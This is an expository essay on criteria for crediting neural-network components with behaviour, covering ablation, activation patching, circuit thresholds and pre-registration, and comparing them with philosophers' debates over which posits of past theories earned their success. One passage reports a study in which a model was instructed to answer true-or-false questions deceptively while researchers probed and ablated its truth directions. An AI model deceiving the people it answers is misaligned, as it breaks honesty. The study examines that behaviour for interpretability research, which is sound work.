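# Setting criteria in advance for crediting parts of a neural network with its behaviour

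## What it means to credit a component, and to set the criterion first

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its parameters. Developers choose a training procedure, which adjusts these numbers until the network's outputs fit the data. People therefore specify how a network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability. Researchers in this field study a network's insides to try to work out what the training produced.

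Many results from research on the inner workings of neural networks are claims such as "these parts of the model are how it picks the right name". A claim that a part, or set of parts, produces a given behaviour is an attribution. To make one, a researcher tests the parts and then applies a criterion, which is a rule for deciding from the test results which parts get the credit. Philosophers of science have long argued over a similar rule for theories. One of them, Kyle Stanford, holds that scientists have had no usable way to tell, at the time, which parts of a successful theory were responsible for its success. Researchers who study networks have one advantage over historians of science because they can switch the parts off and see what happens.

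### The parts of a network

Most of this research concerns language models, which predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a text. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the numbers at each position. Every head and MLP reads from a shared running total and adds its output back to it. The model uses the final total to compute a score, or logit, for each possible next token. The numbers that flow through the network on a particular input are its activations, which change with the input while the parameters stay the same.

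A component is any part of a network that an analyst singles out. It can be an attention head, an MLP, a connection between these, a single neuron (one number in a layer's output), a whole layer, or a direction in activation space (a weighted mixture of many neurons). GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is still the field's usual test subject, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) counts roughly 32,000 connections between them.

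Researchers have not settled which of these is the right unit. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that attention heads do too. Directions tend to match human concepts more closely, but Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that finding them takes extra tools, such as a classifier trained on top of the network. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a network has one true set of parts, and argue that the best division depends on what the researcher wants to explain or control.

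### Switching parts off and swapping them

Ablation removes a component's contribution and measures what changes. The analyst overwrites the component's activation with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value from some other input, then lets the rest of the computation run. The component's effect is the score on a normal run minus the score with the component overwritten.

Crude versions of this disturb too much at once. When a model reads "The Colosseum is in", its activations carry the information that the sentence is in English, that it states a fact about a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Zeroing a component damages whichever of these it carried. Activation patching is more selective, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with this example. The analyst runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations,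 then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one component with its saved value. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries information about the landmark. If the saved activations came from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence instead, the same procedure would trace the language of the prompt.

The direction of the copying matters too. Suppose one prompt elicits the behaviour and an altered prompt does not. Copying a component's activation from the altered run into the normal one ("noising") tests whether the component is necessary. Copying from the normal run into the altered one ("denoising") tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two tests can disagree. If a later component needs correct signals from both A and B, restoring A alone achieves nothing, so only noising detects A. If either signal is enough, only denoising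 does. Real models contain this kind of redundancy. Some heads stay idle until another head fails and then take over part of its work, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backups restored about 70% of the lost effect.

### From a behaviour to a named circuit

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) sets out the procedure that several earlier teams had followed without stating it. One of those teams, Hanna and colleagues, had studied how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17. Their study shows what the analyst decides at each stage of the procedure.

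1. Choose a behaviour. Here it is "name a later year". The analyst decides what counts as one behaviour, and draws the boundary from a human idea of the task.
2. Fix a dataset and a score. The analyst writes many sentences of the same shape, writes altered ones that do not favour any particular ending, and picks a number to measure success. Hanna and colleagues used the probability on later years minus the probability on earlier ones.
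3. Choose the units. Whole heads and MLPs are common, but the analyst may go down to neurons, or treat the same head at two positions in the text as two components.
4. Intervene. This means deciding between zeros, averages and swapped activations, and in which direction to swap.
5. Apply a threshold. In the automated method of Conmy and colleagues, called ACDC, the program works backwards from the output and tries deleting one connection at a time. It makes the deletion permanent if the model's predictions move by less than a number τ, which the user supplies. On the later-year task it kept 68 of the 32,000 or so connections.
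6. Name the circuit. A circuit is the subset of components and connections that is left, together with the claim that it carries out the behaviour. The analyst then proposes a job for each part.

The best-known circuit found by this procedure is the one GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) credited 26 attention heads with this behaviour, sorted them into seven classes, and checked the result with three measures they called faithfulness, completeness and minimality.

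The workflow is less orderly than this description suggests. Conmy and colleagues add that researchers repeat it with a slightly different dataset or unit "until they are satisfied", and Sharkey and colleagues observe that papers rarely show this repetition, only the explanation it produced. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, lists eight choices that go into one run and calls the full set a specification. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, define "circuit" operationally, so what the term refers to depends on the method used to find it.

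### A drop from 4.0 to 3.0

In an invented example, a model completes the sentence about John and Mary, and the score is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". The intact model scores 4.0, and it scores 3.0 with one attention head ablated. Whether the head gets credit for the behaviour depends on how large a drop the threshold requires.

Ablating the head lowers the logit difference from 4.0 to 3.0, a drop of 25%. An analyst who requires a 20% drop would credit the head and one who requires 30% would not, though both thresholds are reasonable. The verdict also depends on which score is used. If only the two names are considered, the same ablation lowers the probability of "Mary" from 98.2% to 95.3%, a drop of less than three percentage points. Accuracy doesn't change at all, because "Mary" is still the more likely name.

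Some researchers avoid a fixed percentage. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, count a head as detected if its effect is two standard deviations from the mean effect over all heads. Suppose ablating the average head in the invented model causes a drop of 0.1. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the threshold is 0.7, and the head passes with its drop of 1.0. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the threshold is 1.1 and the head fails, although its own effect is the same. Backup heads can also hide part of a head's contribution by compensating when it is ablated. If they made up for 70% of the loss, the drop of 1.0 is the remaining 30%, and the head was contributing about 3.3 of the original 4.0.

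So the analyst has to decide how large a drop is large enough, since no measurement of the network gives the threshold. When they decide matters a good deal, because someone who has already seen the 3.0 can defend a threshold of 20% or 30% equally well, and may not notice which outcome they favoured.

### Three meanings of "in advance"

The obvious remedy is to set the criterion first, but people mean different things by "first".

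Setting a criterion in advance may mean setting it before the analyst sees the results. The standard way to guarantee this is pre-registration, a dated public record of the hypotheses, the analysis and the decision rules. Mahale, for instance, fixed the thresholds before running the main experiment. This stops anyone from changing the criterion to fit the results. Analysts can still explore freely beforehand, which Heimersheim and Nanda treat as a separate mode of work. They first sweep the model for candidates, then confirm or reject a definite hypothesis.

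Setting a criterion in advance can also mean setting it before later research has shown which attributions hold up. A rule that credits whatever later studies confirm is retrospective, so it cannot help a researcher who must decide now. A prospective criterion can be applied today, without knowing how the field will judge. Pre-registering a retrospective criterion does not make it prospective. A researcher could register, with a date and a full statistical plan, the rule "credit a head if most studies in the next ten years confirm it", but would have to wait ten years to apply it. The 20% rule can be applied immediately, but registering it adds no reason to expect that later research will confirm the heads above 20%.

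Setting a criterion in advance may also mean setting it before the analyst knows the particular network. This matters when other people adopt the criterion, because they will usually apply it to a different model. Khadka's experiments show the difficulty even within one model, GPT-2 small. They measure faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit alone reproduces the full model's predictions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Khadka first narrows the search to 3,000 promising connections per behaviour. The best score these connections could reach together ranged from 0.85 on one behaviour to 1.00 on another. A single target would have been out of reach for some behaviours and trivial for others, so Khadka set each target a small margin below the measured ceiling. As with the two-standard-deviation rule, the analyst can choose the formula in advance but needs measurements from the network to calculate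 the threshold.

A toolkit with fixed defaults supplies the number in advance. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library for circuit discovery, uses the logit difference and a sparsity setting of 0.3 in its studies unless otherwise stated. Fixed defaults make methods easier to compare, but they are conventions. Separate evidence would be needed to show that components start to be responsible for the behaviour at that setting.

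Pre-registration ensures only the first of these, that the criterion is set before the results are known. An analyst can spend months tuning a threshold on one model, register it, and run the final test on the same model without breaking any rule.

### Producing an output and standing for something

So far "credit" has meant causal credit, the claim that a component produces the output. Researchers often also want to claim that the component accurately represents something in the world, such as the truth of a statement or the identity of a landmark. This representational credit needs different evidence. Suppose an analyst finds a component that makes a model refuse a request. Mueller and colleagues ask whether such a refusal depends on a concept of toxicity or on a surface sign, such as the mention of a demographic group. Ablating the component could reduce refusals by the same amount in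 either case, so ablation alone may not distinguish them.

A component can also earn causal credit while representing almost nothing. A few activations in large language models are far larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that setting these to zero in two LLaMA2 models made the models' ability to predict text collapse, while setting them to their averages did not hurt performance. Their values were the same whatever the input, so they carried no information about it. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) later described them as near-constant signals that let certain tokens attract much of the attention. These activations would rank among the most important parts of the network under a zero-ablation criterion but earn no credit under a mean-ablation criterion.

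The reverse also occurs. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a concept off a model's activations, and a successful probe shows that the information is there. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a 9-billion-parameter model, which they instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They broke the activations into thousands of learned directions and ablated small groups of them. Ablating directions that the probe weighted heavily, but to which the model's answer was not especially sensitive, flipped 6% of answers, against 1% for random directions. Ablating directions that ranked high on both counts flipped between 13% and 27%, depending on how many the team ablated. Even for these directions, the evidence that they affect the answer is stronger than the evidence for what they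 represent. In a check on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False", and the model's accuracy did not rise. The team interprets this as the loss of a truth signal, but ablating a component that simply pushed the model towards the word "True" would have much the same effect.

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, separate four properties that people conflate when they call an internal state a representation: it carries information, the information is relevant to the system's goals, later stages could process its format, and later stages do use it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) uses three conditions from the philosophical literature. The part must carry information about some property, the system must use that information for the task, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent the property.

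That last condition distinguishes representing something from representing it accurately. Suppose a network judges whether two shapes match, and one of its components is normally active when they do. If the component activates for a pair that does not match and causes the network to answer wrongly, it still represents sameness, but inaccurately. Ablation would still credit the component, because it compares the network's outputs with and without the component and does not check the component's activity against the shapes. Philosophers of science make a corresponding distinction when they ask whether the parts of a theory responsible for its success are also true.

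## What past scientists credited, and Stanford's demand for a usable criterion

Scientific realists believe that the best-confirmed theories are at least roughly true, including their claims about things nobody can observe directly, such as electrons. Their main argument is that the success of these theories would otherwise take an enormous amount of luck. Physicists correctly predict how a great many instruments will behave by assuming that electrons exist, which is what one would expect if electrons do exist and behave roughly as physicists describe them. Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle", and philosophers have called this the no-miracles argument ever since.

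### Successful theories that scientists later rejected

The argument works only if false theories rarely succeed. In reply, Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981) listed twelve theories that had succeeded but that scientists had since given up, including the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the phlogiston theory of chemistry, the caloric theory of heat, and the optical and electromagnetic ethers. In Laudan's view, each theory was once well confirmed, and each centred on something that scientists no longer believe in. Laudan guessed, without a count, that there were half a dozen such theories for every highly successful one whose central objects scientists still accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* raises the question of where that ratio comes from.

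Many philosophers read the list as a pessimistic induction, in which most successful theories of the past were false, so today's probably are too. On a more modest reading, if false theories have often succeeded, then success is a poor sign of truth, and the no-miracles argument gives no reason to believe a current theory, whether or not that theory is eventually rejected.

In the 1990s Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos each answered by dividing a theory's posits, the things it describes as existing or holding, into working and idle ones. The working posits are those a given prediction depends on, and the prediction's success supports belief only in them. Augustin Fresnel, for example, worked out how much light a surface reflects while thinking of light as a vibration in a material ether. Physicists still use his equations but have dropped the ether. A selective realist credits his success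 to something in the equations, classes the material ether as idle, and concludes that its rejection doesn't count against realism.

Laudan had foreseen a move of this kind and thought realists would give up a lot by making it. They wanted a theory's success to support their deepest claims about what the world contains, but if success supports only the parts of a theory that were tested, those claims may get no support.

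### Stanford's argument

Stanford (2002), in *No Refuge for Realism*, raised the different problem of how anyone could tell the working posits from the idle ones. Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, developed the historical side of this problem.

1. Selective realists concede that successful theories contain false posits. The success of a current theory therefore justifies belief in its working posits and not in the whole.
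2. Nobody can act on this without knowing which posits of a current theory are the working ones.
3. A retrospective criterion cannot identify them, because a current theory has no successor yet.
4. Nor does such a criterion give evidence about past theories. The realist wants history to show that working posits tend to be true. But if "working" means "kept by later science", and the test of truth is agreement with later science, the two lists are bound to match.
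5. The realist therefore needs a prospective criterion, which scientists could also have applied to past theories at the time.
6. The criteria on offer fail, and so does the judgment of the scientists who built the theories.
7. So nobody is in a position to say which parts of today's theories are safe to believe.

To illustrate the fourth step, suppose an old theory had ten posits and later scientists kept four. A realist calls those four the working posits, compares them with present science and finds that all four are true. The result would have been the same whichever four had survived, so it is no evidence that working posits tend to be true.

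Psillos replied in 2009 that this conflates two questions that historians can answer separately. They can first identify which posits produced an old theory's success, without considering the theory that replaced it, and then check whether those posits survived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the reply with Mercury, whose orbit slowly rotates. Newton's theory accounted for 531 arcseconds per century of this rotation, and the law of attraction was responsible for that result. Einstein could tell this without using his own theory, and he required general relativity to reproduce Newton's law as a limiting case.

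This answers the charge of circularity if someone can carry out the first step without using knowledge of which posits later survived, so it still requires a prospective method. Such a method has to withhold credit as well as give it. The Mercury example shows that physicists could credit a posit that later survived, but not that, before Einstein, they would have withheld credit from the Newtonian posits he went on to drop. Stanford's historical cases concern this withholding of credit.

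### Maxwell and the ether

Nineteenth-century physicists had good reason to trust the ether. Fresnel's wave theory implied that the shadow of a round disc has a bright spot at its centre, which seemed absurd until an experiment confirmed it. In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell found equations for electricity and magnetism in which disturbances travel as waves. The speed he calculated for them from electrical measurements was close to the measured speed of light, so he concluded that light is such a wave. Heinrich Hertz produced waves of this kind in a laboratory in the late 1880s. According to Laudan, Maxwell considered the ether better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in natural philosophy.

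Maxwell also explained why he thought the ether was indispensable. At the end of his *Treatise on Electricity and Magnetism* (1873), in a passage that Stanford quotes at length, he considers energy that leaves one body and reaches another some time later. The energy must be somewhere in the meantime. Maxwell could make no sense of energy existing in empty space, so he held that "there must be a medium or substance in which the energy exists", and that only material things could contain it.

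His successors kept the equations and the waves but gave up the medium. By the early twentieth century they were treating the electromagnetic field as something that exists without any matter to carry it.

Psillos accepts that the ether played a real part in these theories, and argues that the word "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field all along. On this account, the only beliefs about the ether that matter are those that must be true of anything that plays its role, and the belief that it is a mechanical substance is not one of them. Stanford points out that Maxwell had considered whether anything playing that role must be a mechanical substance, and concluded that it must. If Psillos is right, then Maxwell, who understood the theory as well as anyone alive, was wrong about which of his own beliefs mattered. Present-day physicists would need some reason to think they can judge their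 own beliefs better than he did.

How completely physicists rejected the ether is open to some argument. Stanford grants that scholars disagree about Maxwell's idea of the field, and that the modern field carries mass-energy and so counts as "material" in a present-day sense, though not in Maxwell's. Myrvold (2019), in *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*, warns against reading too much into vocabulary. Scientists can drop a word while keeping most of the theory, or keep the word while changing the theory radically. If physicists had kept calling the field "the ether", the ether might now seem to have survived. A retrospective criterion has the same difficulty, because someone has to judge what survived.

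### Lavoisier, Laplace and caloric

Antoine Lavoisier and many of his contemporaries thought heat was a fluid, caloric, whose particles repel one another. They used this repulsion to explain why heat spreads from hot bodies to cold ones, and why bodies expand as caloric enters and pushes their particles apart. They explained why melting ice absorbs heat without getting warmer by saying that caloric could be latent, or hidden.

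The caloric theory's most impressive success was correcting Newton's calculation of the speed of sound in air, which was about 15% too low. Pierre-Simon Laplace reasoned that a sound wave compresses the air as it passes, and that this compression releases latent caloric, which warms the air. Warmed air resists compression more strongly, so the wave travels faster. With this correction, the calculation agreed with measurement.

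Lavoisier, like Maxwell, said explicitly what he considered indispensable. He wrote that "it is difficult to conceive of these phenomena without admitting" that they result from a real and very subtle material fluid. He was committed to a fluid but left its exact nature open ("whatever it is"). Others, such as the chemist Joseph Black, were more guarded. Frost-Arnold's *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* quotes Black calling the material view of heat the most probable he knew but "altogether a supposition". Black nevertheless dismissed the rival view, that heat is motion, as "totally inconsistent with the phenomena".

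By the middle of the nineteenth century, physicists were coming to accept the rival view. They dropped the fluid and its self-repelling particles but kept Laplace's correction, because compressing air does warm it, and in a sound wave the heat has no time to escape.

Psillos therefore counts caloric in the realist's favour, because the correct speed follows from the warming alone, whatever heat is made of. Chang (2002), in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents*, argues instead that beliefs about the properties of material caloric were central to the theory's successes. They may be answering different questions. The shortest derivation of the speed of sound does not need a fluid, but Laplace expected the air to warm because of what he believed happens to a fluid under pressure. Whether the fluid "contributed" depends on whether one examines the derivation or how Laplace reached it. Later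 proposals for a criterion also differ on this choice. What Black and Lavoisier themselves believed is easier to settle, and Cañas (2025), in *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement*, argues that historians' ordinary standards for reading old texts are strong enough to do so.

### How bad was their judgment?

Stanford's third example is the biologist August Weismann, who in 1892 located the hereditary material in the cell nucleus. Weismann argued that because the cells of a body differ so much, the material controlling them must differ too, and must be divided unequally when cells divide. He called this conclusion "inevitable". Biologists now hold that nearly all the cells of a body carry the same genes and differ in which ones are active.

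Maxwell, Lavoisier and Weismann each considered what a thing would have to be like to produce the effects in question, and each gave a definite answer that is wrong by present standards. Stanford draws a new pessimistic induction from this, about scientists rather than theories. He argues that because scientists have repeatedly misjudged which parts of their theories were needed for success, scientists today probably do too.

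The cases are strong evidence that expertise and care don't guarantee a correct judgment, but weaker evidence about how often such judgments are wrong. Maxwell also relied on his equations, and Weismann on the nucleus, and later scientists kept both. In all three errors, a scientist credited something that could have been left out, rather than dismissing something essential. That pattern fits a habit of giving too much credit, which a stricter criterion might correct, equally as well as it fits a general inability to judge.

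A scientist may also need an assumption to find a theory intelligible even when the derivation doesn't depend on it. In 1865 Maxwell derived his waves without the detailed mechanical model of the ether that he had used a few years before, but he still insisted on a material medium. A realist can say that a criterion based only on derivations would have been a better guide than Maxwell's sense of what was conceivable. Stanford's cases don't rule that out, but they do require the realist to state the criterion.

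### Drude's two errors

Even if someone stated a usable criterion that correctly picked out every posit on which a prediction depended, the realist would still have to show that those posits are accurate. An episode from the physics of metals casts doubt on that step.

Metals that conduct electricity well also conduct heat well. In the nineteenth century, physicists found that the ratio of a metal's thermal conductivity to its electrical conductivity, divided by the temperature, is nearly the same for all metals, about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ in standard units. This value is called the Lorenz number. In 1900 Paul Drude explained it by treating the electrons in a metal as a gas of classical particles that bounce off fixed ions. Pizzochero (2025) goes through the calculation in *Two Wrongs Make One Right*.

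In Drude's theory, electrical conductivity is ne²τ/m, where n is the number of electrons per unit volume, e their charge, m their mass and τ the average time between collisions. Thermal conductivity is v²τc/3, where v is the electrons' typical speed and c their heat capacity, the energy needed to warm them by one degree. Dividing the second by the first, and by the temperature T, removes τ and leaves

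L = v²c · m / (3ne²T).

L then depends on the product of v² and c. The classical theory of gases gives v² = 3kT/m and c = 3nk/2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. These values give L = (3/2)(k/e)², or 1.1 × 10⁻⁸. This is within a factor of about two of the measured value and, as in the experiments, does not depend on the metal or the temperature.

Both of Drude's inputs were badly wrong, but the errors nearly cancelled. When Arnold Sommerfeld redid the calculation with quantum mechanics in 1928, his room-temperature value for v² was about 100 times larger than Drude's, and his value for c was about 100 times smaller. Drude was also wrong about how each quantity depends on temperature. He made v² rise with temperature and kept c fixed, while in Sommerfeld's theory v² is fixed and c rises, so the product changes with temperature in the same way in both theories. Pizzochero then asks what would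 have happened if Drude had corrected only one of the errors.

| Speed of electrons | Heat capacity | Predicted Lorenz number |
|---|---|---|
| Drude's | Drude's | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Sommerfeld's | Drude's | roughly 100 times too high |
| Drude's | Sommerfeld's | roughly 100 times too low |
| Sommerfeld's | Sommerfeld's | 2.44 × 10⁻⁸ |

Drude's value for the speed counts as a working posit under any test that changes one posit and checks how the prediction changes, because replacing it with the accurate value ruins the result. The test correctly shows that the prediction depended on Drude's value, but it does not show that the value was wrong. A posit can therefore contribute to a success and still be inaccurate, even where nobody disputes which posits contributed.

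A selective realist can still credit part of Drude's theory. Drude assumed that the same electrons carry both charge and heat, and that one collision time, τ, governs both. These assumptions explain why τ drops out of the ratio, so that the ratio does not depend on how often electrons collide in a particular metal. Sommerfeld's calculation has the same form. But the assumptions do not explain why Drude got roughly the right number, which depended on both of the wrong values.

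Realists can also answer that their claim is about theories in general. A student who gets a high mark by cheating does not undermine the rule that high marks usually reflect understanding. Pizzochero objects that selective realists can no longer use this defence, since they argue case by case about which parts of a theory were responsible for its success. The objection is fair, but one case of cancelling errors cannot show that such errors are common.

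An apparent fluke sometimes has a better explanation. In 1916 Sommerfeld derived the correct formula for the fine splitting of hydrogen's spectral lines without knowing about electron spin, a success Werner Heisenberg later called a miracle. The philosopher Peter Vickers has since argued that Sommerfeld's theory shared enough mathematical structure with the later quantum theory to account for the result. Pizzochero doubts that anyone can do the same for Drude's theory, because later theory did not keep its equations for speed and heat capacity. Drude's theory could also be checked independently, since a classical gas of electrons should add noticeably to the heat that a metal absorbs as it warms. Separate measurements of heat capacity showed no such addition, which exposed an error that had been hidden when the two quantities were multiplied together.

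### What a fair sample would need

Stanford, Laudan and Pizzochero all argue from chosen cases. Mizrahi, in *Historical Inductions*, calls this cherry-picking, whether or not it was intended. In a random sample, every member of the population has the same chance of selection, and Laudan's list and its successors are far from meeting that condition. Mizrahi also argues that the cases fail as counterexamples, because realists claim that success is a reliable sign of truth, not an infallible one. Similarly, a few smokers who never get lung cancer do not refute the link between smoking and cancer.

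The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Mizrahi also collected 124 theories from various sources and picked 40 at random. Scientists still accepted 72% of them, had abandoned 15% and were debating 12%. A random sample is better than a hand-picked list, but this one still favours realism because it counts recent theories as accepted when they may not have had time to fail. Anyone drawing such a sample in 1870 would have counted the ether theory as accepted.

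Mizrahi makes the same complaint about a broader argument that Stanford published in 2006. Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that would have explained their evidence equally well, and are probably still failing to do so. He supports this with eight episodes, including the move from caloric to modern theories of heat. Frost-Arnold, who is more sympathetic to historical arguments against realism, thinks this one leaves out much of the best evidence, because scientists had often thought of the later theory and rejected it. Ptolemy considered a rotating Earth and rejected it. The caloric theorists had read the seventeenth-century authors who took heat to be motion, and had a serious objection: heat crosses a vacuum, where there are no particles to pass the motion along. Daniel Bernoulli published something close to the modern theory of gases in 1738,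 about a century before it was widely accepted.

This weakens the induction about unimagined theories but doesn't affect the demand for a criterion set in advance. If anything, it makes Lavoisier's case worse for the realist. He called a fluid almost unavoidable even though a well-known alternative theory did without one, so his mistake was not just a failure of imagination.

Counting theories, as both Laudan and Mizrahi do, can't settle how well scientists assign credit. That would require a sample of dated judgments in which a scientist states that a particular posit is or is not needed for a particular success. Historians would have to choose these judgments without regard to what happened later, from theories old enough for the outcome to be known, using a fixed rule for what counts as a success and what counts as one posit. The people deciding whether a posit survived should not know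 whether its author had credited it, since, given Myrvold's point about vocabulary, they would have a good deal of discretion.

The sample would also need a comparison group. Suppose historians find 200 posits that scientists called indispensable and 200 from the same theories that they considered optional. If 140 in each group survive, the scientists' judgment didn't predict survival, even though 70% of what they credited lasted. If 140 of the first group survive and only 40 of the second, their judgment did predict survival, despite 60 errors like Maxwell's. Stanford's three cases are compatible with either result.

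Similarly, the philosopher Peter Lewis has observed that if true theories are rare, most successful theories can be false even when success is good evidence of truth. If 20 of 1,000 theories are true, and all the true ones succeed but only 5% of the false ones do, then 20 true theories and 49 false ones succeed. Success still raises the chance that a theory is true from 2% to 29%. We can't see this from a list of only successful theories, like Laudan's, because it leaves out the false theories that failed, which number 931 in this example.

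Historians could test scientists' dated judgments about which posits deserved credit by checking which posits later scientists kept. This would avoid the circularity that Stanford objects to, because the scientists judged before anyone knew which posits would last. But survival would still test a posit's accuracy more than its contribution to a success. Drude's prediction depended on his value for the speed of electrons, yet later scientists did not keep that value. Historians would therefore have to record separately whether a success depended on a posit and whether later scientists kept it.

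## Philosophers' proposals for telling working posits from idle ones

To record whether a success depended on a posit, historians would need a rule for deciding. Selective realists have proposed several, most of which start from a derivation, the chain of reasoning that leads from a theory's posits to a prediction. Historians could delete a posit, look for a substitute, cut the posit down to the part that the prediction needs, or record what the scientist used.

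### Leaving the posit out

In 1993 Kitcher called the idle posits "presuppositional", meaning that scientists think they must exist for the theory to be true but never use them. The test is whether the scientist could have made a successful prediction without the posit. Kitcher holds that Fresnel could have made his successful predictions without the ether. Egg, in *What Is Kitcher's Real Realist Really a Realist about?*, notes that Kitcher later dropped the word "presuppositional" and called such posits "idle wheels".

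Stanford objects that this rule makes every posit idle. In an invented example, a plant breeder who believes in genes predicts that a quarter of a batch of pea plants will have white flowers. She could have made the same prediction from the rule that crosses of this kind give one white plant in four, so on Kitcher's test genes are as idle as the ether. Peters (2014), in *What Elements of Successful Scientific Theories Are the Correct Targets*, points out that if an intermediate result can replace the assumptions behind it, one can go on replacing assumptions until only the observations are left.

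Kitcher accepts that scientists will sometimes misjudge which posits are working, and compares them to an author who is confident of each main thesis in a book but sure that the book contains a mistake somewhere. Stanford thinks this understates the problem, because physicists who gave up the caloric theory were rejecting a main thesis rather than a minor detail.

Egg tries to repair the distinction by crediting only posits with a definite causal role. Wolfgang Pauli proposed the neutrino in 1930 to account for energy that seemed to vanish in a type of radioactive decay. For two decades physicists accepted it because a successful theory needed it, and Egg compares its position to that of the ether in the 1890s. In the mid-1950s, Frederick Reines and Clyde Cowan recorded signals from neutrinos striking protons, and tested and ruled out other possible causes. Egg would credit the neutrino only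 from that point, because it was then causing events that would not otherwise have occurred. Stanford had already objected that scientists once gave causal roles to caloric and phlogiston too. Egg doubts that many discarded posits had a causal role in this stronger sense, but has not worked through the cases. Caloric would be a hard case, since Laplace thought that its release warmed the air in a sound wave.

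### Looking for a substitute

Psillos's test, published in 1999, adds a search for alternatives. A posit is essential to a prediction if it meets three conditions.

1. Together with the theory's other hypotheses and background assumptions, it leads to the prediction.
2. Without it, the rest of the theory does not lead to the prediction.
3. No available alternative could take its place. The alternative must be consistent with the rest of the theory and lead to the prediction. It must also be potentially explanatory, have some independent motivation, and not simply have the prediction built into it.

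The second condition resembles ablating a component of a network. The third is meant to prevent the collapse that Stanford finds in Kitcher's rule. Under it, the breeder's one-in-four rule cannot replace genes, because that rule already contains the prediction.

Psillos then argued that the caloric and ether theories fit the realist's picture, relying partly on what scientists of the time had believed. "Eminent scientists do the required identification all the time", Psillos wrote. Stanford gave the examples of Maxwell and Lavoisier in reply.

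Lyons (2009), in *Criteria for Attributing Predictive Responsibility in the Scientific Realism Debate*, thinks that both Stanford and Psillos overlooked Psillos's own three conditions. The conditions do not mention truth or what later scientists kept. If "available" means available when the scientist made the prediction, anyone could have applied them at the time. Stanford was therefore wrong to say that Psillos had offered no prospective criterion. But Psillos never applied the conditions to the historical cases. He pointed out instead that physicists had abandoned their mechanical models of the ether, and that some had never believed in them. Neither these facts nor the convictions of Maxwell and Lavoisier settle whether a posit met the conditions.

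Lyons also gives an example of a scientist who credited too little. As late as 1910 the chemist Alexander Smith wrote in a textbook that atoms were "a convenient form of speech" and that their usefulness fell far short of proving they existed. Later chemists kept atoms. Maxwell had made the opposite mistake by crediting something that later physicists could do without, so scientists' opinions can mislead in either direction.

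But Lyons does not think the test is usable. It leaves open when an alternative counts as available, what makes it potentially explanatory, and whether it may lose some of the theory's other successes. The test also excludes serious rivals. Einstein's theory of gravity would not qualify as an alternative to Newton's law, because it contradicts the Newtonian assumptions about space and mass that accompany the law. A sun-centred astronomy would not qualify against Ptolemy's either, because it contradicts the circles and spheres he assumed. Yet if Psillos drops the restrictions, some alternative always exists, so no posit is essential.

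The point about Einstein may be unfair, since Psillos asks whether one posit in one derivation can be replaced, and Einstein replaced many at once. But a test that changes one posit at a time has trouble with errors that compensate for each other, as Drude's two wrong values did. Each wrong value counts as essential while the other stays fixed. The accurate pair is never tested, because each accurate value contradicts the rest of Drude's theory.

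### What the scientist used

Lyons prefers a simpler rule, which is to credit every premise that a scientist used to reach a successful prediction. Applying it means finding the text in which the scientist first reached the prediction and reconstructing the argument. It does not matter what the scientist believed or what else might have led to the same result.

Anyone who can follow an argument can apply this rule, but it credits some very strange assumptions. In the 1610s Johannes Kepler correctly predicted that the sun rotates, and does so faster than any planet travels around it. According to Lyons, Kepler's premises included the claims that planets naturally stay at rest and that something streaming out of the sun pushes them along. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams predicted where astronomers would find Neptune by assuming masses of 35.7 and 50 times the Earth's, when the true figure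 is about 17.

Lyons concludes that the rule is a good way of giving credit but does not help realism, because too many of the credited posits are false. Peters thinks that a rule based on the historical route to a discovery gives too much credit even as an account of the success, because scientists often reach a discovery through ideas they themselves reject. Lyons can exclude most of those ideas by counting only the premises of the final argument. Unnecessary detail is harder to exclude. Le Verrier used the figure 35.7, but predicting where to look may have required only a rough idea of the planet's pull on Uranus.

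### Equations with as little meaning as possible

In *The Prospective Stance in Realism*, Votsis (2011) removes such detail by crediting only the mathematical parts of a theory. An equation behind a confirmed prediction gets credit, with its terms given only as much meaning as the prediction requires. Using Fresnel's equations for reflected light requires knowing that a refractive index compares the speed of light in two materials, but not what light travels in, so the equations get credit and the ether does not.

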